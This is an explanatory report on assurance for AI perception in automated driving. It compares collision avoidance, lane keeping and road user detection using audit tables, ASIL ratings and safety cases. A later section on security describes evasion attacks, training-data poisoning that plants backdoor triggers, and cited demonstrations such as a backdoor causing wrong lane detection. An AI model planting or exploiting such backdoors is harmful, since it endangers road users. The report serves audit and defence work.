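# Safety and assurance requirements for AI perception in automated driving: collision avoidance, lane keeping and road user detection compared

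## What do the three functions do, and what would assure them?

Many cars on sale today can brake for an obstacle, stay in their lane and detect pedestrians in camera images. The software that does this relies on neural networks, programs that engineers train on large collections of examples instead of writing out rules. Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road and what is on it. Collision avoidance uses that description to brake or steer when an obstacle is in the vehicle's path. Its most common form is automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which the car brakes by itself when a crash is imminent. Lane keeping steers to hold the vehicle in its lane, from brief corrections to continuous centring. Road user detection finds and classifies pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

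Anyone who builds or approves an automated car must decide how much proof each function needs. The standard probably shouldn't be the same for all of them, because only some failures leave a human time to step in, and some vehicles have no human watching.

### From the camera to the brakes

Take a car driving through a town at 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 25 metres ahead. The line at the edge of the lane has worn away to a few patches of paint. (The scene and its figures are invented; the arithmetic is ordinary physics.)

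*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), divides the driving done by the system into perception, planning and control. Perception uses data from cameras and, in many cars, from radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software may process each sensor's data separately or merge the data first, according to *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a web page from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). In some cars, older, hand-written algorithms still do some of the processing before and after the neural networks.

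Road user detection takes an image and produces a list. Each entry has a box (a set of coordinates in the image), a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the person between the parked cars, the first entry might be "pedestrian, 0.55" because a bonnet still hides half of her body, and a few images later the score might be 0.9. These scores need checking before anyone treats them as probabilities, because a network can give a score of 0.9 to boxes of which only 70 per cent are right. Further software links the boxes from one image to the next, estimates the person's distance and speed, and predicts where she will be a second or two later.

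Lane perception works on the same images and puts out a geometry. A common form is one curve for each lane boundary,

$$y(x) = c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x^2,$$

where $x$ is the distance ahead and $y$ the sideways distance from the car to the line. The coefficient $c_0$ gives the gap to the line right now, $c_1$ the angle between the car's heading and the line, and $c_2$ the bend of the road. Lane keeping takes in this curve, together with the car's speed and steering angle, and puts out a steering command. On the worn stretch the software has only a few patches of paint to fit the curve to, and the coefficients become unreliable. Suppose the error leaves the car heading one degree off. At 50 km/h it drifts sideways by 24 centimetres a second, and a wheel 80 centimetres from the line reaches it after a little over three seconds.

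The car has less time than that to respond to the pedestrian. Collision avoidance takes the positions, speeds and classes of objects, plus the car's own motion, and outputs a decision to brake, steer or do nothing. A simple basis for that decision is the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. At 13.9 metres per second, the car is 1.8 seconds from the pedestrian. If full braking starts 0.3 seconds after the first usable detection and slows the car at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops after 16 metres. If the detection comes half a second later, the car stops after 23 metres, less than two metres short of her. If it comes a full second later, the car hits her at about 33 km/h.

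A detector can be correct but too late to be useful. In 2018, a test vehicle driving autonomously in Tempe, Arizona, struck a pedestrian. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's research service, recounts the investigation's finding that the system detected her and predicted her path only a few seconds before impact, too late for the operator to brake. Brakes can act well within that time, but a person must first understand what is happening.

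### Two functions and a component

Collision avoidance and lane keeping control the car, while road user detection is a component that collision avoidance depends on. Detection mistakes cause harm only if they make the car brake or steer wrongly, or fail to do so when needed. Ranking all three together therefore compares two functions with a part of one of them. A fair comparison would be between road user detection and lane perception, the part of lane keeping that finds the line.

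Collision avoidance also has to respond to objects that fit none of the detector's classes. In 2020 a car in Taiwan drove into a truck that lay overturned on a highway, a crash that even excellent pedestrian detection would not have prevented. According to JRC, preliminary studies suggest that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene, and that the radar's resolution may have been too low to place the truck in the car's lane.

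A perception component causes harm only through the systems that use its output, so it is easy to rate it too low. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) examines an AI perception component with no rating on the ASIL scale, the car industry's measure of how strict safety work has to be, and argues that it can still lead to safety risks. The component is part of a system supervised by a driver, who might be assumed to deal with any software errors. In some newer designs, a single network handles everything from image to steering, so an examiner may not find a separate component to rate.

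### Missed detections and false activations

An engineer has to choose a confidence threshold, and the system ignores every box that scores below it when deciding whether to brake. A higher threshold reduces false activations, in which the system responds to something that is not there. For example, it might brake fully for a shadow or for the picture of a person on a poster. But a higher threshold also increases missed detections, in which the system fails to respond to something real.

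The following numbers are invented. Engineers test a detector on 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian in the car's path and on 100,000 harmless scenes that contain something roughly human-shaped. The car brakes whenever the detector draws a box with a confidence score above the threshold. In a year, one car meets 10,000 such harmless scenes and one real emergency.

| Threshold | Missed, out of 1,000 pedestrians | False, out of 100,000 harmless scenes | False activations per car and year |
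|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 3 | 0.3 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the detector misses only one pedestrian in 200, but the car brakes hard for no reason about every nine days. The driver behind may not stop in time, and the owner will want to turn the system off. At 0.8, the owner has one false activation in about three years, but the detector misses one pedestrian in twelve. False activations add up even though the error rate is tiny, because harmless scenes are so much more common than emergencies. No threshold makes both kinds of error rare, so reducing both requires a better detector or a second sensor that fails in different circumstances.

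Engineers can also require persistence, for example that the system detect the same pedestrian in five images in a row. This removes false detections that appear only briefly. At ten images a second, it also delays detection by 0.4 seconds, in which the car in the scene above travels 5.6 metres. A late detection does not count as a miss, but with a pedestrian 25 metres away it can have much the same result.

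The same dilemma arises in lane keeping. A higher threshold for detecting paint makes the function less likely to mistake a repaired crack in the asphalt for a lane line, but more likely to stop working where the markings are worn.

The right threshold depends on whether a driver can step in. A designer of AEB for an ordinary car can justify a high threshold because the driver is already responsible for braking and the system is only a backup. That argument no longer holds without a driver, because nobody can brake for a pedestrian the detector missed or press the accelerator to cancel a false stop.

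### Who is driving, and under what conditions

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for driving automation. Its levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
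|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 3 | Drives, under certain conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives, under certain conditions, and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | Need not intervene |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Need not intervene |

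Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which a human must supervise at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. (SAE keeps the words "driver assistance" for Level 1 and calls the two together "driver support".)

SAE International excludes AEB from this scale, along with lane keeping that only nudges the car back, because both intervene for a moment while the driver goes on driving. If they must have a level, it is 0. Continuous lane centring is Level 1, or Level 2 when the system also controls speed. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, which includes avoiding crashes. The same braking software can therefore be a backup in one car and a main safeguard in another.

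The levels also assign roles, but people may not do what their role requires. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while a Level 1 cruise control is running still has the role of driver. "Supervised" on a data sheet means only that someone has a duty to watch.

At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the system requests it. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. That could be enough time for a human to respond to the worn lane marking, but not to a pedestrian 1.8 seconds away, so a Level 3 car on that street would have to avoid her without human help, as a Level 4 car would. The human fallback at Level 3 therefore protects, roughly, against perception failures in lane keeping but not in collision avoidance.

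Manufacturers can exclude difficult cases by restricting the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature relies on a digital map, other sensors or the path of the vehicle in front. If they stay faded for longer, it asks the human to take over.

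Real ODDs have been narrow. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the Level 3 systems of Mercedes-Benz and BMW worked only in good weather and up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways until regulators allowed higher speeds. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do much the same, while hands-free systems that a driver must still supervise are spreading faster. Limiting an ODD to motorways excludes most pedestrians, but worn lane markings are harder to exclude.

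### Why nobody can check a learned model line by line

If the braking rule were one line of ordinary code, such as "brake if the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds", an inspector could find the line, compare it with the written requirement and test it at 1.1 and 1.3 seconds.

There is no such line of code for "find the pedestrian". Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so engineers train a network instead. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's output matches the labels that people have attached to example images. An inspector can print out every weight and still not learn how the network recognises a pedestrian, because no single weight represents raincoats or legs half hidden by a bumper. The inspector therefore has neither a complete specification to check against nor a place in the program where the requirement is written.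 JRC describes the logic of such systems as not explicitly defined, and opaque even to experts.

That leaves testing the network from outside, on a limited set of samples. The JRC brief points to weather, lighting, vegetation, road layouts and driving habits, which together produce far more situations than any data set captures. ITF adds that even billions of test kilometres would not guarantee encountering nearly all the dangerous situations.

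According to the ITF report, it is also hard to decide what a certificate covers, because AI code may go on rewriting itself after approval. This concern now looks overstated for automated driving. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules do not allow a system to rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time, according to a briefing from a Canadian law firm (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Updates still make a certificate's coverage unclear, because a manufacturer that retrains its detector on new images ships a different set of weights, and the earlier test results were obtained with the old set.

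### What assurance would consist of

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. An audit is an outside examiner's check on whether that evidence and argument are sound. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting.

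For the scene in the town, a safety case might open with the claim that in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops for any pedestrian who steps out at least 25 metres ahead. Three supporting claims would have to hold. The first is that the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration, which engineers can measure on a track. The second is that the decision rule triggers in time, which they can check by inspecting the rule if it is ordinary code. The third is that the detector supplies a usable bounding box early enough in all but a stated fraction of cases, and for this they have only statistics from a test set. An auditor would examine the third claim first and ask how many of the test pedestrians were children, wore dark coats, or came out from behind a parked van.

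For lane keeping, the designer would only have to claim that the software either finds the line or recognises a poor fit early enough to hand the steering back, not that it finds every worn line. Emergency braking cannot hand back control in this way. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* recommends developing argument and evidence together with the system. This makes sense here because a designer who works out early what the third claim requires can still change the camera or lower the speed limit in the ODD.

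An audit can also address deliberate interference. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes separate security audits for AI components because existing vehicle cybersecurity standards may not apply to them.

The safety case is becoming a legal requirement for automated driving. The proposal behind the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. Bennett Jones adds that the manufacturer's safety management system must be audited, and that the framework is not binding in Canada until domestic regulation implements it. The rules cover Levels 3 to 5, so they don't apply to automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car with a driver at the wheel.

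## How have the functions been compared so far?

An auditor needs criteria for examining a safety case. In 2022, the established car standards had none specific to neural networks. The car-parts supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜVIT) and BSI began to write some in a joint project. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the project aimed to produce generic requirements for AI in cars, along with methods and tools for testing them.

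*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) presents 50 requirements, three of which the team tried out in a trial audit. To choose an example function for the audit, the team compared ten, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and road user detection. The resulting table was meant to help them find a suitable example for the trial, so it should not be read as a ranking of risks.

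### Ten functions, five categories

Four of the ten functions control the car directly: collision avoidance, lane keeping, lane changing and adaptive cruise control, which holds the distance to the vehicle in front. Global path planning works out the route. Traffic sign assistance shows the driver the signs that currently apply, and driver monitoring warns a driver who is drowsy or distracted. The remaining three supply information to other functions: road user detection, map-based localisation (working out where the car is) and behaviour prediction (estimating where other road users will go next).

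Alagarswamy and colleagues count the perception that a function needs as part of that function. In their table, the row for collision avoidance therefore includes both detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake, and it covers some of the same software as the row for road user detection. Lane perception has no row of its own, so readers cannot use the table to compare it with road user detection, which would be a fairer comparison.

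The category *safety relevance* rates how much a function matters to the safety of the whole vehicle, from none to high. The team wanted an example with at least some safety relevance because they were writing criteria for functions that can hurt people.

Despite its double name, *complexity/auditability* refers only to how much testing an examiner must do to establish the remaining risk. "Complex" means that an audit would take a lot of work.

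*Attack applicability* rates how feasible it is for an adversary to make the AI component fail, as unrealistic, complex, medium or simple. The rating depends on whether an attack scales, what access it requires, and whether anyone has published or demonstrated one. The last factor partly reflects how much attention researchers have paid to a function, so a function that nobody has tried to attack may look safer than it is.

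*Required resources* covers the resources needed to build an example in the laboratory. Public data sets and ready-made implementations reduce them, while large models and heavy computation increase them. This matters to a research project with a fixed budget, but it does not affect how dangerous the finished function is on the road.

Of the five category names, *Generalizability* is the most likely to mislead. In machine learning, generalisation usually means how well a model performs in conditions that its training data did not cover, such as snow for a model trained on summer images. The team used the word to mean how far the results of the trial audit would also apply to other functions. A function scores well if it shares sensors or perception components with other functions, or if it affects planning or control in the same way. "Transfer of evidence" would be a clearer name. None of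 the five categories measures how well a function performs in new conditions.

The table gives the ratings for the three functions and, for contrast, three of the others. An upward arrow means that the value made a function suitable for the trial, "o" means that it made the function partly suitable, and a downward arrow means that it made the function unsuitable.

| Function | Safety relevance | Attack applicability | Complexity/ auditability | Required resources | Generalizability |
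|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | High ↑ | Medium o | Complex o | High ↓ | High ↑ |
| Lane keeping | High ↑ | Simple ↑ | Medium o | Medium o | Medium o |
| Road user detection | High ↑ | Medium o | Complex o | Medium o | Medium o |
| Behaviour prediction | High ↑ | Unrealistic ↓ | Complex o | Medium o | Low o |
| Driver monitoring | Medium o | Unrealistic ↓ | Medium o | Medium o | Low o |
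| Traffic sign assistance | Low o | Simple ↑ | Simple ↑ | Low ↑ | Medium o |

Collision avoidance and road user detection have the same ratings for safety, audit effort and attack, which is plausible because the detector is part of collision avoidance. Collision avoidance costs more to rebuild, and its results would transfer more widely, probably because it also includes planning and control. Lane keeping would be easier to audit and to attack than either.

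### Why traffic signs won

The team first removed every function that failed a basic requirement. It excluded global path planning because it had no direct safety relevance and attacks on its AI component seemed unrealistic. It excluded driver monitoring and behaviour prediction because an adversary would find an attack very hard or impossible. This is presumably because the camera that watches the driver is inside the car, and behaviour prediction works largely on the output of other components, so an outsider cannot feed it input directly.

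Behaviour prediction was dropped only because the trial was meant to include attacks, and nobody can attack this function. For assurance purposes, its removal is odd, because it has the same ratings as road user detection for safety relevance, audit effort and resources. A car that wrongly predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on can hit her when she turns left, even if no attacker is involved.

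Four more functions were excluded because reproducing them in a laboratory would take too many resources: collision avoidance, which includes braking for pedestrians, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation. According to Alagarswamy and colleagues, these functions typically need larger models, and fewer data sets are available for training and testing them.

The remaining candidates were lane keeping, road user detection and traffic sign assistance. The first two were more relevant to safety, while traffic sign assistance was simpler and cheaper. The team gave feasibility more weight than safety relevance and chose traffic sign assistance, because with the resources they had, they could try out more of their requirements on a simple function. More complex and safety-relevant functions could follow once the requirements had proved workable.

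This was a sensible way to start, because it is better to discover that a requirement is vague or impossible to test while working on a sign classifier than after spending a year building a braking system. But it meant that the function chosen had the lowest safety relevance of the final three, and that its advantages were all matters of convenience.

### What happens when the table is read as a risk ranking

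Lane keeping has an upward arrow for attack applicability because it is simple to attack, which is useful to a researcher who wants to stage an attack but bad for the people in the car. The arrows don't measure how important a function is. Traffic sign assistance has three, collision avoidance and lane keeping have two each, and road user detection has one, so ranking the functions by arrows would put detecting pedestrians below displaying a traffic sign icon on the dashboard.

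Ignoring the arrows and using only the verbal ratings helps, but not enough to rank the functions by harm. Seven of the ten functions, including all three compared here, have the top rating for safety relevance. The column therefore separates these three from traffic sign assistance but not from one another. Collision avoidance and lane keeping could both be rated "high" even if failures of collision avoidance killed ten times as many people.

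The ratings are also relative. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn that "low" only places a function towards the lower end of the ten they considered. If they had left out the four functions rated "complex" for audit effort (collision avoidance, lane changing, road user detection and behaviour prediction), lane keeping would have been among the hardest functions in the list to audit. A "medium" in one column also does not correspond to a "medium" in another, which is one reason why adding up a function's ratings is meaningless.

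It is unclear how the team arrived at each value. They name the factors they considered but report no scoring rules, such as what an attack must achieve to count as "simple". They also don't report whether several people rated the functions independently and, if so, how often they agreed.

How much agreement would be reassuring? Suppose two experts independently sort the ten functions into simple, medium and complex, and agree on seven. Some of that agreement is luck. If the way they use the labels would make them agree on four by chance alone, a common correction, Cohen's kappa, gives

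$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.7 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 0.5,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than luck. (The experts and their figures are invented.)

At 0.5, small differences between ratings would not be very reliable, and the ratings for the three functions never differ by more than one step. Collision avoidance differs from lane keeping in four columns, and road user detection differs from each of them in two. A difference could disappear if one expert changed the rating in one cell.

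The choice of traffic signs is much more robust. If collision avoidance had needed only medium resources, it would have remained a candidate, but traffic sign assistance would still have been simpler and needed fewer resources. The ratings were good enough for the team to pick a practice case, but ranking the three functions is a more demanding use of them.

### One rating for cars with and without a driver

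The table's biggest gap is probably the lack of a column for the level of automation. Alagarswamy and colleagues give each function a single rating that covers both driver assistance and automated driving.

The "low" rating for traffic sign assistance depends on defining the function narrowly, as showing signs to the driver without adjusting the speed. The team add that if an automated driving system used the same output to regulate speed, the function might receive ASIL A, the least strict of the four ASIL levels. BSI gives the example of an attack that makes an AI system mistake a stop sign for a 100 km/h speed limit. An attentive driver would only see the wrong symbol on a display, but a car that drives itself and relies on that output may not stop at the junction.

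The rating for driver monitoring changes in the opposite direction. The team consider the function important where the driver must supervise assistance systems and be ready to step in quickly. A driverless Level 4 shuttle has no driver to monitor, so "medium" would be too high there. At Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, "medium" could well be too low.

For all three main functions, a single rating of "high" leaves out the difference a supervising driver makes. A supervising driver is a better safeguard against a drifting car than against a missed pedestrian, and without a driver there is no human to correct either error. A table meant to guide assurance would need at least two rows for each function, one with supervision and one without.

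### Comparing layers and vulnerabilities instead

Fernández Llorca and eleven colleagues (2025) divide the driving system into layers rather than functions, and the threats to it into types. Their study is the published version of the 2024 preprint *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, which proposed separate security audits for AI components.

They explain in more detail than the 2023 team did how they reached their judgements. Twenty-one academics from several disciplines met in an online workshop, where each introduced a topic and took questions on it. A smaller group then studied the chosen areas in depth. Such discussion brings out objections that a lone rater would miss, but it can also hide disagreement once everyone settles on one text.

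The layers are localisation, perception, planning, control, human-vehicle interaction and system management. (The study refers to at least seven layers but lists only these six.) The group judged that AI plays a predominant role in localisation, perception, planning and human-vehicle interaction, a somewhat smaller one in control, and only an occasional one in system management, which handles things like faults and data logging.

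Road user detection belongs to the perception layer, while collision avoidance and lane keeping each involve perception, planning and control. Comparing the functions by layer therefore avoids the double counting in the 2023 table, where the pedestrian detector appears both in its own row and inside collision avoidance. It also shows an examiner which layers of a function are likely to contain learned parts.

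But the division puts pedestrians and lane markings in the same layer, so it cannot help anyone decide which of the two detectors needs stricter proof. The group do not rank the layers by danger either. They say the AI in all of them arguably counts as a safety component, a legal term for a part whose failure endangers people. The difficulty is that nearly everything in a self-driving car can hurt someone if it fails. The 2023 team had much the same problem, and gave seven functions out of ten the top safety rating.

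For security, the group look at three kinds of threat. In evasion, an attacker alters what the system sees while it is in use, for example with graffiti on a road sign. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes an error only when it appears. The third kind is the leaking of private data or of the model itself. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* grades the evidence for such vulnerabilities on a scale of four levels:

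| Level | What somebody has shown |
|---|---|
| I | The vulnerability exists in a type of algorithm used in cars, but on an unrelated task such as face detection |
| II | It exists on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs |
| III | It also appears in experiments with a vehicle or a similar testbed |
| IV | It has affected a vehicle on the road |

Unlike the 2023 ratings, this scale has a rule for each value, so two people who read about the same experiment would usually put it on the same level.

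The preprint's examples also allow a rough check on the 2023 ratings for attack applicability. They include altered traffic signs and a backdoor that produced wrong lane detections on a small test vehicle, both at level III, and an attack on lidar data that hides an object, at level II. These levels fit the ratings of "simple" for traffic signs and lane keeping and "medium" for road user detection. The fit is loose because the examples are a selection, and the attack on lane detection required tampering with training data, which is harder to arrange than putting a sticker on a sign.

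Global path planning fits less well. The 2023 team called attacks on it "unrealistic", but the preprint lists a level II demonstration in which poisoning made a route planner choose a worse route. Both judgements can be right, because an attack demonstrated in a laboratory may still be impracticable against a real car.

The scale rates vulnerabilities by what researchers have shown, so one may be rated level II only because nobody has yet tried it in a vehicle. It also leaves out how much harm an attack would do. The evidence is thin even at level IV, the highest level, where the example is a crash between a Tesla and a truck that the group think probably involved no attacker.

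A comparison by vulnerability leads to a different kind of advice. The group recommends that auditors check any production model for backdoors, whichever function it serves, but says an outside audit for model theft can remain optional. This gives auditors a list of checks but no order for assessing the functions. One could combine the two approaches by keeping the rows of the 2023 table and replacing its attack ratings with levels of evidence, so that another examiner could at least verify that column.

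### What became of the follow-up project

The trial with traffic signs was meant as a first step. When the preparatory project started, *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* (Hammerschmidt) reported a plan for a follow-up that would test the requirements on two functions. A technical guideline could then serve as a basis for international rules at the United Nations. BSI (2022) published supplementary material to prepare practical tests on two functions. Alagarswamy and colleagues hoped to add at least one function beyond traffic signs, to use real hardware and test facilities as well as simulation, and to audit systems already in operation in industry.

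The follow-up, AIMobilityAudit, had the same three partners and was due to run until September 2024. According to the announcement in B2B Cyber Security, the project was meant to produce concrete test criteria and recommendations for future safety tests of motor vehicles.

In January 2025, BSI brought its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, under the agenda item on AI in vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*). The guideline is probably a result of AIMobilityAudit, although the catalogue entries do not mention the project. It appeared four months after the project's planned end, and a consultancy's blog post, Advisori's *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, credits AIMobilityAudit with a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria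 for AI systems, which is close to the guideline's title. Judging by that title, the guideline describes a method for writing and testing requirements, and there is no sign that BSI rated the ten functions again.

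## How much harm follows when each function fails?

The 2023 table rates collision avoidance, lane keeping and road user detection all "high" for safety relevance, so it can't be used to rank them by harm. Carmakers can make finer distinctions with ISO 26262, the industry's standard for protection against faults in electrical and electronic systems. Under this standard, engineers rate each way a function can fail instead of the function as a whole. They use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) scale, which runs from A up to D. A rating of QM ("quality management") is below A and means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough.

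### From three judgements to one letter

Engineers first list the hazards, such as "the car steers when it should go straight", and the situations in which each could occur. They then assign three classes to each combination of hazard and situation.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
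| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the chance that the car is in a given situation, such as on a motorway in traffic, and does not depend on how often the function fails. Controllability is the chance that the people involved, including the driver of the car behind, can still avoid the harm by reacting in time.

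The verbal labels are vague, but the standard gives numbers for some classes. One method in the standard assigns S3 when the chance of injuries in the top two grades of a six-grade medical scale is more than 10 per cent. A situation that takes up more than 10 per cent of driving time counts as E4. C2 can mean that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers would avert the harm, and C3 that fewer than 90 per cent would.

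ISO 26262 prints the result for each combination in a lookup table with 36 cells. The whole table follows from a sum:

$$S+E+C = 10 \Rightarrow \text{D},\quad 9 \Rightarrow \text{C},\quad 8 \Rightarrow \text{B},\quad 7 \Rightarrow \text{A},\quad \text{less} \Rightarrow \text{QM}.$$

A hazard rated zero in any class gets no ASIL. For a fatal crash (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) that hardly anyone could avert (C3), the class numbers add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If most drivers could avert the crash (C2), the hazard gets ASIL C.

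Adding the classes makes sense if each step stands for a factor of about ten, because adding steps then amounts to multiplying probabilities. In C3, more than one driver in ten fails to avert the harm, compared with between one in a hundred and one in ten in C2. A difference of one letter then corresponds to roughly a tenfold difference in risk. This is only a rule of thumb, since nobody can say that a fatal injury is exactly ten times as bad as a severe one.

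The last step is to give the hazard the worst letter it received in any situation. The result therefore depends on how finely the engineers divide the situations. "Driving in town" is common, but "driving in town at dusk, in rain, on a bend, with a cyclist on the right" is rare, and an engineer who rates only such narrow situations will arrive at a low exposure and a less demanding letter.

An ASIL sets how much rigour is required to prevent a failure. It does not predict how often the failure will happen, and a potentially fatal hazard may still be rated ASIL A or QM if the situation is rare or easy to control.

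ISO 26262 also deals only with malfunctions, such as a processor crash. A detector may miss a pedestrian while every part works as designed, because it has never learned to recognise her. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, assign such errors to a separate standard, ISO 21448. The distinction does not reduce the harm to the pedestrian, and the questions about severity, exposure and controllability apply to both kinds of error.

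### Steering too much and steering too little

Lane keeping has the most detailed public analysis of the three functions. At the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, rated a generic system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They combined speed, road type, driver manoeuvres and the presence of pedestrians into 48 situations, and repeated the exercise for each level of automation. These are three of their five hazards:

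| Failure | Level 1, and Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, and the car leaves the lane | B | D | D |
| Steers too much, and the car leaves the lane | D | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D | D |

In one worked example of steering too little, a car runs off a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h and hits something rigid. The crash can kill (S3), people often drive at such speeds (E4), and an inattentive driver can hardly prevent it (C3), which gives a rating of D. With an attentive driver the rating drops to B, which is consistent with the sum of the three scores if controllability moves from C3 to C1 and nothing else changes.

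An attentive driver helps a lot when the system steers too little and not at all when it steers too much, and rough arithmetic makes this difference plausible. At 130 km/h, a car heading one degree off its line drifts sideways by 63 centimetres a second. A wheel 80 centimetres from the line reaches it after 1.3 seconds, and drivers make corrections of this kind all the time. If a fault instead steers the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the same wheel reaches the line in 0.7 seconds, and the car is still picking up sideways speed. On an undivided road, the car may then meet oncoming traffic, and Becker and colleagues assume a head-on collision in their worked example for this hazard.

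In one cited experiment, disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning sound or vibration, and cars went up to about a metre over the line. A driver that slow would start to correct the fault just as the car crossed into the other lane.

The column for an inattentive driver at Level 2 is the most important part of the table. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. The analysts had read several reports of drivers who did not, so they rated the level twice, once for designs that make sure the driver stays engaged and once for designs that don't. A companion study, *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), gathers the evidence for this decision. In simulator experiments, less than an hour of automated driving lengthened drivers' braking response by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. Other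 research found that drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 360 metres. The driver may also not know that the system has been compensating for a slippery surface, or which parts of the automation are still working.

A carmaker can therefore claim a B rating for steering too little only if something keeps the driver attentive. The 2023 team rated driver monitoring only "medium" for safety relevance, but lane centring's rating can differ by two letters depending on it.

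At Levels 4 and 5, the D rating rests partly on an assumption about controllability. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for cars that may not have a steering wheel, so Becker and colleagues chose C3 throughout and did not count on any other system to intervene. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report commissioned by the UK's transport ministry, likewise finds that the standard's concept of controllability, developed for cars with a driver in the loop, needs tailoring for automated driving.

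The assumption is cautious, but it makes ASILs less useful for comparing functions than they are when a driver supervises. Once C is 3 everywhere, any failure that can kill in an everyday situation scores 10, which is ASIL D. All five lane-centring hazards are rated D from Level 3 upwards, and missing a pedestrian would be too.

A driverless car also influences its own exposure. It can slow down near a school or keep away from the line when a lorry approaches, so the situations that engineers rated occur less often than they assumed. One could instead set a maximum frequency for each kind of harm, such as one severe injury in a given number of million hours, and ask the developer to show that the whole car stays below it. That would restore the differences that the letter ratings lose, although such low frequencies are hard to prove.

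### Braking too late and braking for nothing

Public ratings for AEB are harder to find. Most carmakers keep their ASILs private for competitive and liability reasons, according to *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020). That report, also from Volpe, rates AEB for a 40-foot city bus with a trained driver at the wheel. It assigns ASIL C to failing to brake and to braking too hard or for no reason, and ASIL B to braking too weakly.

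For cars, the bus study cites J2980, an SAE International guidance document, which gives a range of ASIL B to C for excessive braking and QM to ASIL D for insufficient braking. The D rating comes from failures in which the brake pedal itself may stop working, whereas the pedal still works when AEB fails.

Return to the pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, and suppose that AEB does nothing. A crash at town speeds can kill her, so severity is S3. The other two classes are harder to choose, because AEB exists for precisely those moments in which the driver has not braked. An engineer can account for this in two sensible ways:

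- Count all driving in streets with pedestrians. That is common (E4), and nearly every attentive driver brakes in time (C1). The sum is 8, so the rating is B.
- Count only the emergencies that the driver has overlooked. Those are rare (E2, say), but by definition the driver is no help (C3). The sum is again 8.

Mixing the two approaches produces misleading ratings. Combining exposure class E4 with controllability class C3 gives ASIL D, but treats the driver as inattentive on every trip. Combining E2 with C1 gives QM, but credits the driver twice, once for making emergencies rare and once for handling them. These classes are illustrative, and a real analysis would have to justify each one. Analysts who agree on all the facts can therefore rate a missed pedestrian anywhere from QM to D.

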